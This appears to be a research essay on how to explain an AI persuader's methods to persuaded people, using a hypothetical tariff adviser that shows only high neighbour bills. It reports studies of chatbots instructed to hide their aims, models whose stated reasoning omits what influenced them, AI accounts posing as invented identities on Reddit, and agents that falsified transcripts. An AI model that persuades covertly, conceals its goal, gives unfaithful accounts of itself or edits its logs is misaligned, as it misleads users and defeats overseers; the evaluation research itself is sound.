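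Disclosing the intent and instructions cut the shift in attitudes roughly in half, and the estimated effect was in the same direction on all 60 issues. People argued back more, both in their heads and in the chat, and felt colder towards the chatbot, but they were not significantly angrier.

The acceptability rating is the most useful result for evaluators because it is close to an approval question. Participants said whether the campaign's approach was acceptable, whether it felt manipulative and whether campaigns should operate like this. People who had seen only the AI label gave nearly the same answers as people who had seen nothing. An evaluation that used the identity version would probably have the same problem, and evaluators would learn very little about the method from its approval rate.

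The fuller disclosure clearly lowered acceptability, by 0.34 points compared with the label. But the average rating was still slightly above the midpoint of the scale, even after people read that the chatbot had been told to hide its goal.

This experiment doesn't show how far approval would fall in an approval-based evaluation, because the disclosure came before the chat. The disclosure informed people but also made them harder to persuade, and people who are less persuaded may approve less for that reason alone. A rough calculation suggests that this explains only part of the drop in approval. People who began 50 points more favourable to the policy rated the campaign's methods 0.72 points more acceptable. If attitudes after the chat matter as much as attitudes before it, the 6.8 points of lost persuasion would explain about 0.1 of the 0.34-point drop.

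An explanation given afterwards could have a weaker effect, because the persuasion has already worked, or a stronger one, because people feel tricked. Michaelsen's review gives slight support to the stronger effect. In some of the nudge studies it covers, people thought worse of whoever had nudged them when they found out later, while other studies found no such change when people were told in advance.

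The researchers also tested the longer card only as a whole, so it is unclear whether people minded that the chatbot was meant to change their opinion or only that it was instructed to hide this. An electricity company would need to know, because it could easily remove an instruction to hide the adviser's purpose but would still want to sell tariffs.

In the book experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, by contrast, the warning and "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce the choice of sponsored books. Shoppers knew which books the chatbot was promoting, but not that it was talking down the others. The labels may have failed because they left out the method, or because shoppers expect a shop to promote things. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite earlier research in which a disclosure added little when the intent to persuade was already obvious.

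### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

EU law requires at least the identity version. Under the legal text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, providers must ensure that people know they are interacting with an AI system, at the latest when the interaction begins, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, and according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

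Article 50 does not require the provider of a chatbot to disclose its aim, its sponsor or its methods. Even a company that uses AI to recognise people's emotions must disclose only that the system is operating, not what it is for. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr modelled their AI label on the chatbot rule, so their results suggest that an operator could comply fully and leave people no better able to judge its methods.

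They recommend borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which require that people be able to see who sponsored an advertisement and, if the advertiser used personal data to target them, the main criteria it applied. Those rules don't govern chatbots. Following them would add the sponsor and some of the personal data to the tariff explanation, but would still not reveal the hidden bills.

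### The explanation is a second influence

Anything evaluators write about the method can itself change people's minds. Michaelsen calls a nudge with a disclosure message a "double nudge", since people may react to the message's tone, its timing, or to being informed at all. In one experiment the review describes, the disclosure had a separate effect on people's choices that was nominally larger than the effect of the nudge it disclosed. Some messages in this literature also pressure people, such as one telling participants that going along with the nudge would guarantee the researchers' objectives.

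Disclosure could also raise approval. If the company writes "We want to be completely open with you about how our adviser works", a household may reward the openness and forgive the selective use of bills. *Why Policymakers Should Be Transparent About the Behavioural Interventions They Use* (Bruns and Paunov, 2021) reviewed 87 tests of disclosed nudges. Disclosure made the nudge more effective in 33 tests, made no difference in 52 and weakened it in two. Explaining the mechanism significantly increased effectiveness, which suggests that a fuller explanation does not always make people more critical.

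However, the evidence is weaker than those counts suggest. In their later meta-analysis of 23 publications, Bruns and colleagues found only a small positive effect of disclosure on behaviour (0.12 standard deviations). The effect disappeared when they looked only at experiments that included a group without any nudge, and their corrections for publication bias gave conflicting results. They also suspect that messages asking people to help the researchers inflated the result. They found no significant effect on perceptions, such as how people viewed the nudge or its source.

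The nudge studies give little reason to think that disclosure usually raises or lowers approval, but they may not carry over well to AI persuasion. About 88 percent of the effects concerned default options, mostly in low-stakes choices, and people often failed to understand the disclosure. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, by contrast, found that people judged a persuader differently after learning that it had been ordered to conceal its aim. The effect of an explanation probably depends heavily on whether it reveals something people object to.

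### Vague explanations and loaded ones

An explanation can fail by being vague, so long that people give up reading it, or so alarming that they reject a method that did them no harm.

Smith and colleagues developed a tool for exposing a chatbot's tactics. The first version had a side panel that listed every tactic and hidden incentive found so far, with definitions and excerpts. In interviews, 12 people who had tried it described the amount of information as overwhelming, and they rarely used the panel. They preferred a small tag under each suspect reply that named the broad kind of pressure, with the details one click away. A household that receives six pages about meter data and comparison effects may likewise be overwhelmed and approve just to be done with it.

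Loaded wording is harder to avoid because it can be accurate. Suppose the honest adviser shows a household the typical bill in its street. An unfriendly explainer could write, "The system analysed your private consumption data and used social pressure to change your behaviour." Much the same facts would sound harmless if the explanation were, "It used your meter readings to compare your bill with the typical one nearby."

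In the three-arm experiment, the fuller disclosure made participants view the campaign less favorably, even though an automated check rated 95.7 percent of the chatbot's 12,681 factual claims as accurate. Participants may have had good reason to object to the concealment, but a highlighted box headed "Important" could also have made an ordinary attempt at persuasion sound sinister. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

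Smith and colleagues' results are ambiguous in a similar way. After the conversation, they told all their participants about the chatbot's hidden aim. Those who had seen its tactics tagged as manipulative during the conversation still rated its advice 0.34 to 0.51 standard deviations lower than the others did. Perhaps they understood more about what it had done, or remembered the word "manipulative". They had also been less persuaded in the first place.

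In an approval-based evaluation, a vague explanation is worse than a loaded one because it benefits the operator and a high approval rate doesn't reveal it. A loaded explanation can at least be detected if evaluators also describe an honest adviser in the same style, because approval of that adviser will fall too.

### Templates and marked transcripts

A fixed template would take some of these choices away from the operator. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr in effect used one, since only the policy position on their card changed across the 60 issues. A template for the electricity adviser could require an entry for each of the seven items, in plain words and with a limit on length. If evaluators look for omissions and find none, they should record that in the entry, because otherwise a company could delete an unfavorable finding without readers noticing.

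Quoting the persuader's instructions word for word prevents a reassuring paraphrase, and it reveals the objectionable part when the instructions contain it, as they did in the three-arm experiment. But the electricity adviser may have learned in training that high bills sell tariffs, while its instructions read "Help customers understand the benefits of hourly pricing." The template should therefore also describe what the adviser did across many conversations, such as how often it showed a bill below the street's average. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that a disclosure depends on what the operator reports, and argue that it should be binding and open to audit.

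Households could also read their own transcript with the relevant passages marked. This makes the explanation specific. Participants in Smith and colleagues' interviews wanted to see the suspect phrase highlighted in the original message rather than described elsewhere. In the final tool, opening a reply showed the highlighted phrase, the name of the tactic, a sentence on how it might influence the reader, and the hidden incentive it might serve.

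Deciding what to mark was difficult. Two of the researchers independently labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately (kappa scores of 0.35 to 0.49, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). An AI classifier hardly agreed with them, scoring between 0.01 and 0.11. To avoid this problem, the researchers made their chatbot choose a tactic before writing each reply, then marked the replies according to its plan. Evaluators of a commercial adviser usually won't have such a plan, and if the adviser supplies one, they can't accept it without checking.

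Marking has a more basic problem in the tariff case, because the transcript contains no sentence in which the adviser hides the low bills. An evaluator could highlight the three high ones, but they are true and look innocent. Costello and colleagues' debriefing, in which a second AI rebutted the first one's false claims, would not help either, because there are no false claims to rebut. To expose an omission, evaluators need a record of what the adviser could have shown, set beside what it did show. Smith and colleagues did something similar when they ended their summary with a note on what a healthier version of the assistant would have done. For the household, a list of every bill in the street with the three chosen ones circled might explain more than a page of text.

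Optional details suit a tool that people use during a chat, but they are risky in an evaluation. The households that click for more are probably those that were already suspicious, and any approval from the rest would apply only to what was on the first screen. Any detail that could change the verdict should be on that screen.

### Reporting approval at each level

No template can settle how much detail is right, so evaluators could randomly assign people to different levels and publish every result. Suppose 1,000 persuaded households are split evenly among the four versions of the tariff explanation. Approval might be 84 percent with the identity version, 82 with the purpose version, 79 with the method version and 43 with the full one. The company could then no longer advertise the 84 percent without also showing the 43. The sharp drop between the method version and the full one would also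 suggest that households mind the hidden bills, or learning how well hiding them works, far more than the sales motive or the use of their data.

With 250 households per version, each figure has a margin of error of up to about 6 points, so small differences mean little. The large fall could also come from the length or tone of the full version. Evaluators can check this by writing the same four versions for the honest adviser. If its approval slips only from 86 to 80 percent, the full version's length or tone isn't causing the large fall. If it drops to 50, the evaluators need to rewrite the template before they attribute the fall to the selective adviser's method.

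No study appears to have measured approval in this way. The acceptability ratings in the three-arm experiment come closest. They show why the spread matters, because the label alone would have suggested that disclosure makes no difference.

Evaluators should first quote the figure for the full version, the only one that mentions the hidden bills, provided that the wording passes this check and people understood it. The lower levels are still worth the sample they use, because they show how much an operator could gain by saying less.

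Households that received a shorter version should get the full one before the study ends, if only out of fairness. Evaluators can then ask them the approval question again and see who changes their answer. Smith and colleagues asked the same five questions about the chatbot's advice before and after revealing its hidden aim, and ratings fell both for people who had seen its tactics tagged and for those who hadn't. Some households will stick to their first answer to look consistent, so evaluators should report second answers separately from the answers of households that read the full version from the start.

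## Explanations written by the persuader

The electricity company already has everything it needs to write the explanation: the transcript of every conversation, the household's meter readings and all the bills in the street. Nobody is better placed to tell a household that the three neighbours it saw had the three highest bills in the street. The adviser could also write 1,000 personal explanations in minutes, at almost no cost.

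An explanation written by the persuader may be false, either because the company lies or because the adviser can't describe its own behaviour correctly. It may also persuade households to approve even though every sentence in it is true, and fact-checking would not catch this. Both problems occurred in a famous psychology experiment.

### Milgram's report to his participants

In 1961 and 1962, Stanley Milgram told volunteers at Yale that they were helping with a study of punishment and learning. An experimenter instructed them to give a man in the next room an electric shock for every wrong answer, increasing the voltage in steps up to 450 volts. The man was an actor and the shocks were fake. In the best-known version, 65 percent of the volunteers continued to 450 volts.

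When critics called his obedience experiments unethical, Milgram pointed to a questionnaire he had posted to the participants. *The Obedience Experiments*, a chapter on the controversy, reports that 83.7 percent had positive feelings about taking part and 1.3 percent had negative ones.

Milgram sent the questionnaire with his own report on the experiments, so participants received his case for the deception along with the request for their verdict. According to The American Scholar's *New Insight on a Famous Study*, the report explained the deception and why he thought it necessary. He also wrote to participants that their experiments were "the first efforts to understand [obedience] in an objective, scientific manner".

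Haslam, Reicher and colleagues (2015) examined the replies in Yale's archive for *'Happy to have been of service'*. They argue that participants' happiness at having taken part is what needs explaining, and they trace it to Milgram's skill in convincing them that they had contributed to something progressive. Reicher told The American Scholar that participants were "confused, ambivalent, even troubled" while they couldn't see the scientific benefit. One participant wrote that he had disliked giving the shocks but had complete confidence in the instructor. His counterpart in the tariff case would be a customer who dislikes the selective bills but trusts the company.

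Earlier recordings suggest what people thought before they received the report. The actor who played the experimenter interviewed many participants straight after their sessions and secretly recorded them. Hollander and Turowetz (2017), in *Normalizing trust*, analysed 91 of these interviews, 46 of them with people who had gone to the maximum shock. Jarrett (2017), in *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the “obedience experiments” were not really dangerous*, summarises the reasons those 46 gave for continuing. About 72 percent said at least once that the man hadn't really come to harm, and just under 60 percent said they had been following instructions. Fewer than a quarter mentioned the importance of the experiment. Across all 91 interviews, only six people used the word "science" or "scientific".

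The difference between the interview and questionnaire answers doesn't measure the effect of Milgram's report, because the interviews were about why people had carried on, while the questionnaire asked how they felt about having taken part. Most of those interviewed also didn't yet know what the study was about, so they could hardly have praised its contribution to understanding obedience. Haslam and Reicher (2018), in *A truth that does not always speak its name*, replied that the interviews confirm and extend their own account of why people obeyed. That argument matters less for an evaluation of persuasion because, whoever is right about the motives, pride in the science seems to have been rare before the report and common after it.

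Relief could also explain the gladness more simply, since many participants learned from the report that nobody had been hurt. Milgram could have separated relief from persuasion by sending some people the facts without the justification, but there is no sign that he did. A later experiment by Ring and colleagues (1970), which *The Obedience Experiments* describes, doesn't separate them either. It used a similar procedure, and people who received a full debriefing that validated their behaviour were generally positive about it, while people who received no debriefing were more negative. But the debriefed group received both the facts and the reassurance, so either could explain the difference.

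Evaluators should be wary of the 84 percent for two further reasons. Discover's *Seven Things You Didn't Know About Stanley Milgram* reports that people who had obeyed and people who had refused gave much the same answers. Their experiences were very different, so the approval measure may not be measuring the experience at all. Also, only 659 of the 800 volunteers gave feedback, according to The Independent. Missing replies alone can't explain the result, though, because even if none of the others were glad, the true figure would be about 69 percent, still a large majority.

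### What participants learned, and when

Milgram's first article on the obedience experiments described an "interview and dehoax" and a friendly reconciliation with the man in the next room. Readers took this to mean that every participant learned the truth before going home. The Open University's *Psychological research, obedience and ethics* still teaches that Milgram revealed the experiment's true purpose immediately.

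The journalist Gina Perry found in the archive that only participants in the last few versions of Milgram's experiment received a full and honest debriefing, as Russell (2024) recounts in *Stanley Milgram's Obedience Studies*. The first 600 or so, about three-quarters of the total, apparently heard that the shock machine's labels were meant for "mice and small rats", so the man receiving the shocks had been in less pain than he seemed. They left believing that they had given real shocks. Milgram withheld the truth because he would run out of people to deceive if word got around New Haven that the shocks were fake. One participant later searched the newspaper's death notices for the man he thought he might have killed.

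Griggs and Whitehead (2015), in *Coverage of recent criticisms of Milgram's obedience experiments*, write that most participants learned the full story only from the report and questionnaire of July 1962. The earliest participants had completed their session about eleven months before.

Brannigan (2013), in *Stanley Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, is sympathetic to Perry but notes that she had recordings of only 140 of the 780 sessions and could trace few participants after fifty years. Her evidence of lasting trauma is therefore anecdotal. The finding about the debriefings is stronger, because Alan Elms, one of Milgram's research assistants, confirmed that most participants didn't learn from the immediate debriefing that there had been no shocks.

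Milgram first gave most of his participants a false explanation that calmed them down. Months later, in a July report, he gave them a true one that also argued his case. An evaluator who checked only that report for accuracy might have passed it.

Brannigan reports that Milgram assured participants face to face that their reactions were normal and understandable. In his private notes, Milgram called those who obeyed "moral imbeciles". An explainer who wants a favourable answer has good reason to leave out such remarks, and a participant who had read them might have answered differently.

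The report didn't fully win over every participant. Herb Winer, a Yale academic who took part, was furious for days and confronted Milgram in his office. He came to admire Milgram after learning the experiment's real purpose, but half a century later he still hadn't forgiven Milgram for putting him through it. A question about whether he was glad to have taken part would have captured only one of these reactions.

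Milgram's deception did serve research, and that bears on whether it was acceptable, so it would be too harsh to treat his justification as mere manipulation. The electricity company might likewise point out that hourly pricing shifts demand away from the evening peak, and some households would rightly care. The problem is that the operator alone chooses which reasons to give. Evaluators could ask the approval question after a bare account of the method, then let the company make its case, and then ask again. The difference between the answers would show how much the company's case changed approval, which Milgram's single mailing could not measure. This design is untested, and some people would stick to their first answer.

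### Credit for volunteering an explanation

Part of the advantage of explaining yourself may come from the act itself. *Transparent by choice* (2022) reports two online experiments on this. Participants chose a study to complete from five categories sorted by length, with the 11–13 minute category preselected. Every category paid the same. One group read only a data protection notice. The other two groups also read why the designers had preselected that category. One of these groups read that the law required the explanation, and the other read that the designers were giving it voluntarily.

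| Explanation of the preselected option | Kept it, first experiment | Kept it, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% (37 of 61) | 44.4% (24 of 54) |
| Required by law | 56.7% (38 of 67) | 52.5% (31 of 59) |
| Voluntary | 94.3% (66 of 70) | 71.4% (40 of 56) |

The very wide gap in the first experiment is hard to interpret because only the voluntary text appeared in large type inside a bright frame. Afterwards, 89 percent of the voluntary group could identify the purpose of the preselection, compared with 42 percent of the mandatory group. In the second experiment, the researchers made both texts equally prominent, and understanding was about the same (84 and 80 percent). The share of people who kept the option was still 19 percentage points higher in the voluntary group. With fewer than 60 people per group, the true gap could be anywhere from about 2 to 36 points, so the direction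 of the effect is more believable than its size.

These participants were following a nudge, and nobody asked them whether they approved of it. They also read the explanation before choosing, as in most nudge experiments. Still, the result suggests that people can respond more favorably to the same facts when the writer claims to have volunteered them. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, people who read a voluntary explanation thought the designer was more sincere, which partly explained why they followed the nudge.

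An electricity company that professes openness could gain this credit, but that is easy to prevent. If evaluators require the explanation, every version, including the one for the honest adviser, should include the same plain statement that they required it. The credit may also be limited, because the researchers doubt that the effect would survive when the purpose conflicts with people's interests, as it often does in commerce. For example, a household that reads about the hidden low bills may not care who decided to mention them.

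### Faithfulness and how to test it

Milgram knew what he had done in his experiments, but an AI system can give a fluent account of its own behaviour that is wrong, even when nobody meant to deceive.

Researchers traced the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, while it added 36 and 59, and found that they included a kind of lookup, roughly "something near 36 plus something near 60". But when asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one, and did not mention the lookup. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, use this as one of several cases in which a model's account differs from its computation. Similarly, if asked how it sold the tariff, the electricity adviser might describe how a good salesperson sells tariffs rather than what it did.

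The missing property is called faithfulness. Barez and colleagues count an explanation as faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors behind an output and correctly describes how they worked together. It doesn't have to list every internal step. An unfaithful explanation can still be plausible, so reading an explanation carefully isn't enough to tell whether it is faithful.

Researchers usually test faithfulness by planting a cue:

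1. They put a question to the model and record its answer.
2. They ask again, with a cue that points to a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C."
3. They keep only the questions on which the model switched to the answer the cue suggested.
4. They count how often the model's written reasoning admits that the cue influenced it.

If 100 answers switch and the reasoning mentions the cue's influence in 40 of them, the rate is 40 percent. *CRoS* (2026) describes a strict version of this measure, which uses only open-ended questions that the model first answered correctly and cues that point to a wrong answer. These restrictions make it hard to attribute a switch to the model's confusion or a lucky guess.

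In early tests, models' explanations often left out what had influenced their answers. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues arranged multiple-choice questions so that the correct answer was always in the same position, and the explanations from GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 never mentioned this pattern, even though it influenced their answers. Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models that write out long reasoning before they answer. When a cue changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue about 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so about 39 percent of the time.

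In the broadest follow-up, *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 openly available reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions with six types of cue. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent across models. The rate was only 53.9 percent for cues that exploited sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had found that larger models reasoned less faithfully on most tasks. Young found that a model's family and training predicted its acknowledgement rate better than its size did. Because the rates vary so much, evaluators would have to test the particular adviser rather than rely on a typical rate.

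In Young's most relevant result for households, a keyword search found acknowledgements of the cue in about 87.5 percent of cases in the models' preliminary "thinking" text, but in only about 28.6 percent in their answers. Young takes this as a sign that the models recognise the cue's influence and suppress it in what they tell the user. A keyword count is weak support for that, because a model can mention a cue without recognising that the cue changed its answer. Even so, the lower figure is the one to worry about, because a household would read only the answer. An evaluator should also ask for the thinking text, if the company keeps it.

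### Objections to the planted-cue test

The test may count faithful reasoning as unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the cue, and Barez and colleagues cite a warning that such tests can overstate unfaithfulness. For instance, a professor's opinion might lead a model to reconsider option C and find a good argument for it. That argument would have led to the answer, even though the written reasoning leaves out the professor's opinion. The scoring is also imprecise. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases produced rates up to 12.9 points apart.

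In an evaluation of persuasion, though, leaving out the prompt is the failure that matters. Suppose the company's instructions mention that the hourly tariff earns it more, and the adviser then looks for arguments for that tariff and finds some. An explanation that lists those arguments might count as faithful on the looser standard, but it would not tell the household what it most wants to know, which is that the adviser was told the company earns more from this tariff.

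The other doubt is whether results from quiz questions apply to persuasion. They might overstate how well models would explain their own persuasion. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful when the prompt influences the answer only through the written reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites earlier work which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. An explanation written after the sale meets neither condition, because it can't have influenced the conversation it describes and the adviser doesn't need it to be accurate.

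### Whether a model can know what moved a person

Even a perfectly faithful account would cover only the adviser's side of the conversation. Suppose the account ends, "I think the comparison with your neighbours is what convinced you." The adviser couldn't know this without knowing what the household would have done if the comparison had been left out, and the transcript doesn't contain that.

The conversation contains some clues about why a customer switched. A customer who types "€160? That's ridiculous" has probably noticed the neighbours' bills. But a nurse who charges her car at three in the morning might type the same thing and switch because of the car. Customers can't reliably identify the reason by introspection either, because people tend to think persuasion works on others more than on themselves. The adviser also can't assume that its most forceful tactics caused the switch. In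 Akbulut and colleagues' experiments, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, so a model that attributed its success to appeals to fear would often have been wrong.

The company knows more than its adviser about why households switched, because it can vary the adviser at random and count how many households switch. If the switching rates are like those in the full tariff explanation, the company can truthfully tell any household that switched that the selective bills more likely than not made the difference. It can't make a stronger claim, and the adviser can't make even this one because it doesn't have the switching rates.

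No study appears to have tested whether a model can identify which of its techniques persuaded a particular person, so this is an inference from what the evidence would have to look like. Until someone tests it, an explanation shouldn't include the adviser's guess. A wrong guess could also flatter the person, as in "You weighed up the figures carefully and made your own decision", and that kind of sentence raises approval rates.

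### Checking the adviser's account

Evaluators should still ask the adviser to explain itself, but they should check its explanation. The adviser has access to information that evaluators may not, which makes it a good source of leads. For example, it might mention that it used the household's payment history when nobody outside the company knew it had those records. Such an admission is stronger evidence than a denial, because the company gains nothing by making it up.

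Evaluators can also measure the adviser's candour by comparing its account with one that someone outside the company writes from the records. They should collect the adviser's account first, so that the adviser can't copy the independent one. After comparing the two fact by fact, they can test how the differences affect approval by giving each version to a random group of persuaded households. Suppose 78 percent approve after reading the adviser's version and 46 percent after reading the independent one. Some of that 32-point gap may come from tone. A third group could read the adviser's text with only the missing facts inserted, and if 50 percent of them approve, the omissions account for 28 of the 32 points.

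The planted-cue test would also adapt well to persuasion. In half of a set of simulated sales conversations, evaluators could add a line to the adviser's instructions saying, for example, that the company earns €90 more a year from each household on the hourly tariff. If the adviser shows typical bills less often in those conversations, the line has changed its behaviour, and the evaluators can count how many of its explanations mention the €90. No study appears to have done this. The test needs no human participants, so it could be run thousands of times before any household sees the adviser's messages. An adviser that leaves out the €90 in most of those runs shouldn't be explaining to customers why it recommended the tariff.

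## Explanations written by an independent party

An outside explainer has no reason to flatter the adviser, but it wasn't part of the conversation, so it has to use records to work out how the adviser persuaded people. The electricity company holds nearly all of those records.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

In late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. The accounts posted more than 1,000 comments, although the forum's rules banned undisclosed AI content. The researchers told the moderators in March 2025, and the moderators announced it publicly in April.

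The moderators' announcement listed accounts the AI had used, so users could check whether they had argued with one. It described some of the identities the AI had invented, including a rape victim and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. It also disclosed that another AI model had guessed people's age, gender and politics from their posting history to tailor replies to them, which users would not have discovered by rereading the comments.

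The moderators knew all this only because the researchers told them and shared a draft of their paper. One of the researchers' prompts falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent, which no one could have learned from the comments alone.

The moderators had complained to the university, and they also used the announcement to argue that the university should block publication. Many of the replies were furious, but they are poor evidence of how the persuaded people would have judged a bare account of the method, because anyone could reply, whether or not an AI had argued with them. Users of the forum award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view, and the AI accounts had received more than 100. Asking the users who awarded those deltas whether they approved would have given better evidence and come close to an approval-based evaluation, but apparently nobody asked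 them.

### The records an explainer needs

For the tariff adviser, an outside explainer would need four kinds of record and one kind of experiment.

| Source | What the explainer can learn | What it still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The adviser showed three bills of €160 or more | Which bills it could have shown instead |
| Instructions | The company told it to sell the hourly tariff, and perhaps to hide that aim | Habits it picked up in training |
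| Data it held | The three bills were the highest in the street | Which of the data it used |
| Training objective | The company rewarded it for each household that switched | Which habits the reward produced |
| Experiments that remove a technique | How many switches depended on hiding the low bills | Whether a particular household was one of them |

The training objective matters most when the instructions look innocent, since a reward for sales may be enough to teach an adviser to hide low bills. A company may well think the objective is irrelevant.

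*AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers from March 2025, describes an exercise in which auditors looked for a goal that researchers had trained a model to have and to conceal. The team that could only exchange messages with the model failed to find it. In a later comparison of eight techniques, analysing the data and the model's internal features worked best. According to the digest, the training had made the source of the goal easier to find than it would be in a real model, so the result is better evidence against relying on conversations than for relying on training records.

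Outside investigators don't always get the access they need. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes how two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents at another company. They spent six days on site and had about 1,300 transcripts, but they couldn't question the main model involved. METR also found that the agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. The operator of a tariff adviser can edit the adviser's logs, even if the adviser itself probably can't. The operator should therefore send the logs to the evaluators as the conversations happen, before anyone knows which ones will be embarrassing.

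### A chatbot that read heart rate and pupil size

A transcript can be complete and accurate without showing how a chatbot chose its arguments. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that adapted its arguments to signals from people's bodies. Twenty-four people wore a virtual-reality headset with a heart-rate sensor and cameras that measured their pupils. Each had four spoken conversations of six to eight minutes with a chatbot running on GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they held.

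In two of the conversations, the chatbot received the signals after every turn, along with instructions to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and not mention the signals. In the other two, it received neither. Participants wore the same headset throughout. They had one conversation of each kind before they knew about the sensing. The experimenter then told them that the chatbot would read their heart rate and pupil size, and they had one more of each.

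Before they knew, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with sensing and 2.33 without it. Afterwards the gap shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33, which could easily be chance, and ratings were lower overall. In the two halves of the study combined, participants moved at least one point towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and in 12 of 46 without.

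The disclosure may not have caused the lower ratings, because the informed conversations always came last and people could have tired of the chatbot. However, the ratings fell abruptly at the midpoint rather than gradually. The researchers found no matching change in how far people's opinions moved, though with so few participants they could have missed one. They also asked how persuasive the chatbot was, which is different from asking whether people approved of it.

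An outside explainer would have difficulty detecting the sensing because the transcripts contain only short arguments about topics such as AI and education. Wei and colleagues did find a trace of it when they compared all 96 conversations. On average, 68 percent of the chatbot's replies contained a question mark when it had the signals, compared with 92 percent when it didn't. But they already knew which conversations had used sensing. An explainer without that knowledge would probably never look for the pattern, and seeing fewer question marks would hardly lead anyone to suspect that the chatbot was using signals from users' pupils.

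Even people who knew about the sensing couldn't see how it worked. One participant said, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it." Wei and colleagues recommend a log of which signals were available, when the model received them and which instructions were active. An explainer could use it to at least tell people when the chatbot had been using their heart rate, even if not how it interpreted the data.

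### Experiments that remove a technique

To find out which technique changed people's minds, the explainer needs the adviser to talk to new, randomly assigned households with one technique removed at a time. In the tariff example, 60 in 100 households switch after talking to the usual adviser, and 27 switch when it shows typical bills instead of selected ones. Suppose 55 switch when it still shows selected bills but stops estimating each household's own bill. The explanation should then put the selective bills first and can mention the personal estimate later, because removing the selective bills lowers switching by 33 households in 100 and removing the estimate lowers it by 5.

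A study would need only about 32 households per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between 60 and 27 percent, but about 1,500 per group for the difference between 60 and 55 percent. Simulated customers would cost far less, but another language model playing a pensioner may not react as a pensioner does.

A preliminary test by Wei and colleagues shows that removing one technique at a time can also give a misleading answer. Four researchers read a chatbot's replies to 63 remarks, without knowing how it had produced them, and judged whether it was adapting to the person's emotion.

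| What the chatbot had | Judgements that it was adapting |
|---|---|
| Signals and instructions to use them | 99.6% |
| Instructions only | 15.1% |
| Signals only | 2.8% |
| Neither | 7.1% |

Taking away the signals lowers the figure by 84.5 percentage points, and taking away the instructions lowers it by 96.8. An explainer who tried only those two removals might credit each with nearly the whole effect, when in fact the chatbot needed both. (The judges were looking for visible adaptation. The main study always switched signals and instructions together, so we don't know how much each contributed to persuasion.)

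The opposite mistake is more worrying because it would help the operator. Suppose the adviser also warns that fixed prices are about to rise, and either the warning or the selective bills is enough to persuade most people. Removing either one alone then changes little, so both look harmless. To catch this, the explainer has to test techniques in combination, which takes four versions of the adviser for two techniques and eight for three. It would be sensible to limit these tests to techniques people are likely to object to.

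### Tags from the persuader's own plan

Smith and colleagues built DISARM, an interface that tags a chatbot's manipulative replies. It looks like an independent explainer. Among the 250 people who saw no tags, opinions moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the chatbot's hidden aim, compared with 3.3 points among the 238 who saw them. Both groups rated the chatbot's advice from 1 to 7 before and after they learned of the hidden aim.

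| Rating of the advice | No tags, before | No tags, after | Tags, before | Tags, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 4.91 | 3.93 | 3.76 | 3.15 |
| Well-rounded | 4.54 | 3.66 | 3.20 | 2.73 |
| Biased | 4.30 | 5.28 | 5.55 | 5.85 |
| Helpful | 4.74 | 4.09 | 3.70 | 3.29 |
| Would act on it | 4.24 | 3.63 | 3.23 | 2.81 |

People who saw no tags became much more critical once they knew the hidden aim. Yet on all five questions, they still rated the advice more favorably than the tagged group had before the aim was disclosed. A single disclosure at the end had less effect than tags during the conversation, but an approval-based evaluation has to rely on explaining afterwards. The difference may be partly because the untagged group had come to agree with the chatbot. The questions were also about the advice, so a household-style verdict on the method could have been different.

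The tags were accurate in only a limited sense because, as Smith and colleagues acknowledge, they came from the chatbot's own plan. Nobody independently checked that each reply carried out the plan, and a tactic outside it would have gone untagged. No participant in the early interviews rejected a tag outright, but this is only mildly reassuring because the sample was just 12 people from the researchers' own networks, who were talking to a more blatant version of the chatbot.

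When the researchers tried to label tactics from the text alone, as an outsider would have to, they often disagreed. So DISARM shows how people respond to annotations made with the persuader's cooperation, but not that an outsider could produce them.

Broader categories don't seem to solve this. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana, 2025) sorted appeals into only three kinds, logical, emotional and credibility-based, but GPT-4 and a human annotator still agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.33. An outside explainer would do better to avoid naming tactics where it can and report what people can count, such as the bills, because two people may disagree about whether the adviser used "social pressure".

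### Explanations from a model's internal activity

An explainer might also examine the adviser's activations, the long lists of numbers that a language model computes between reading a message and writing a reply. Researchers have begun to translate these into English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method in which one model writes a description of an activation and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The researchers train both models to make the rebuilt version match the original, so descriptions that carry more information earn a higher reward.

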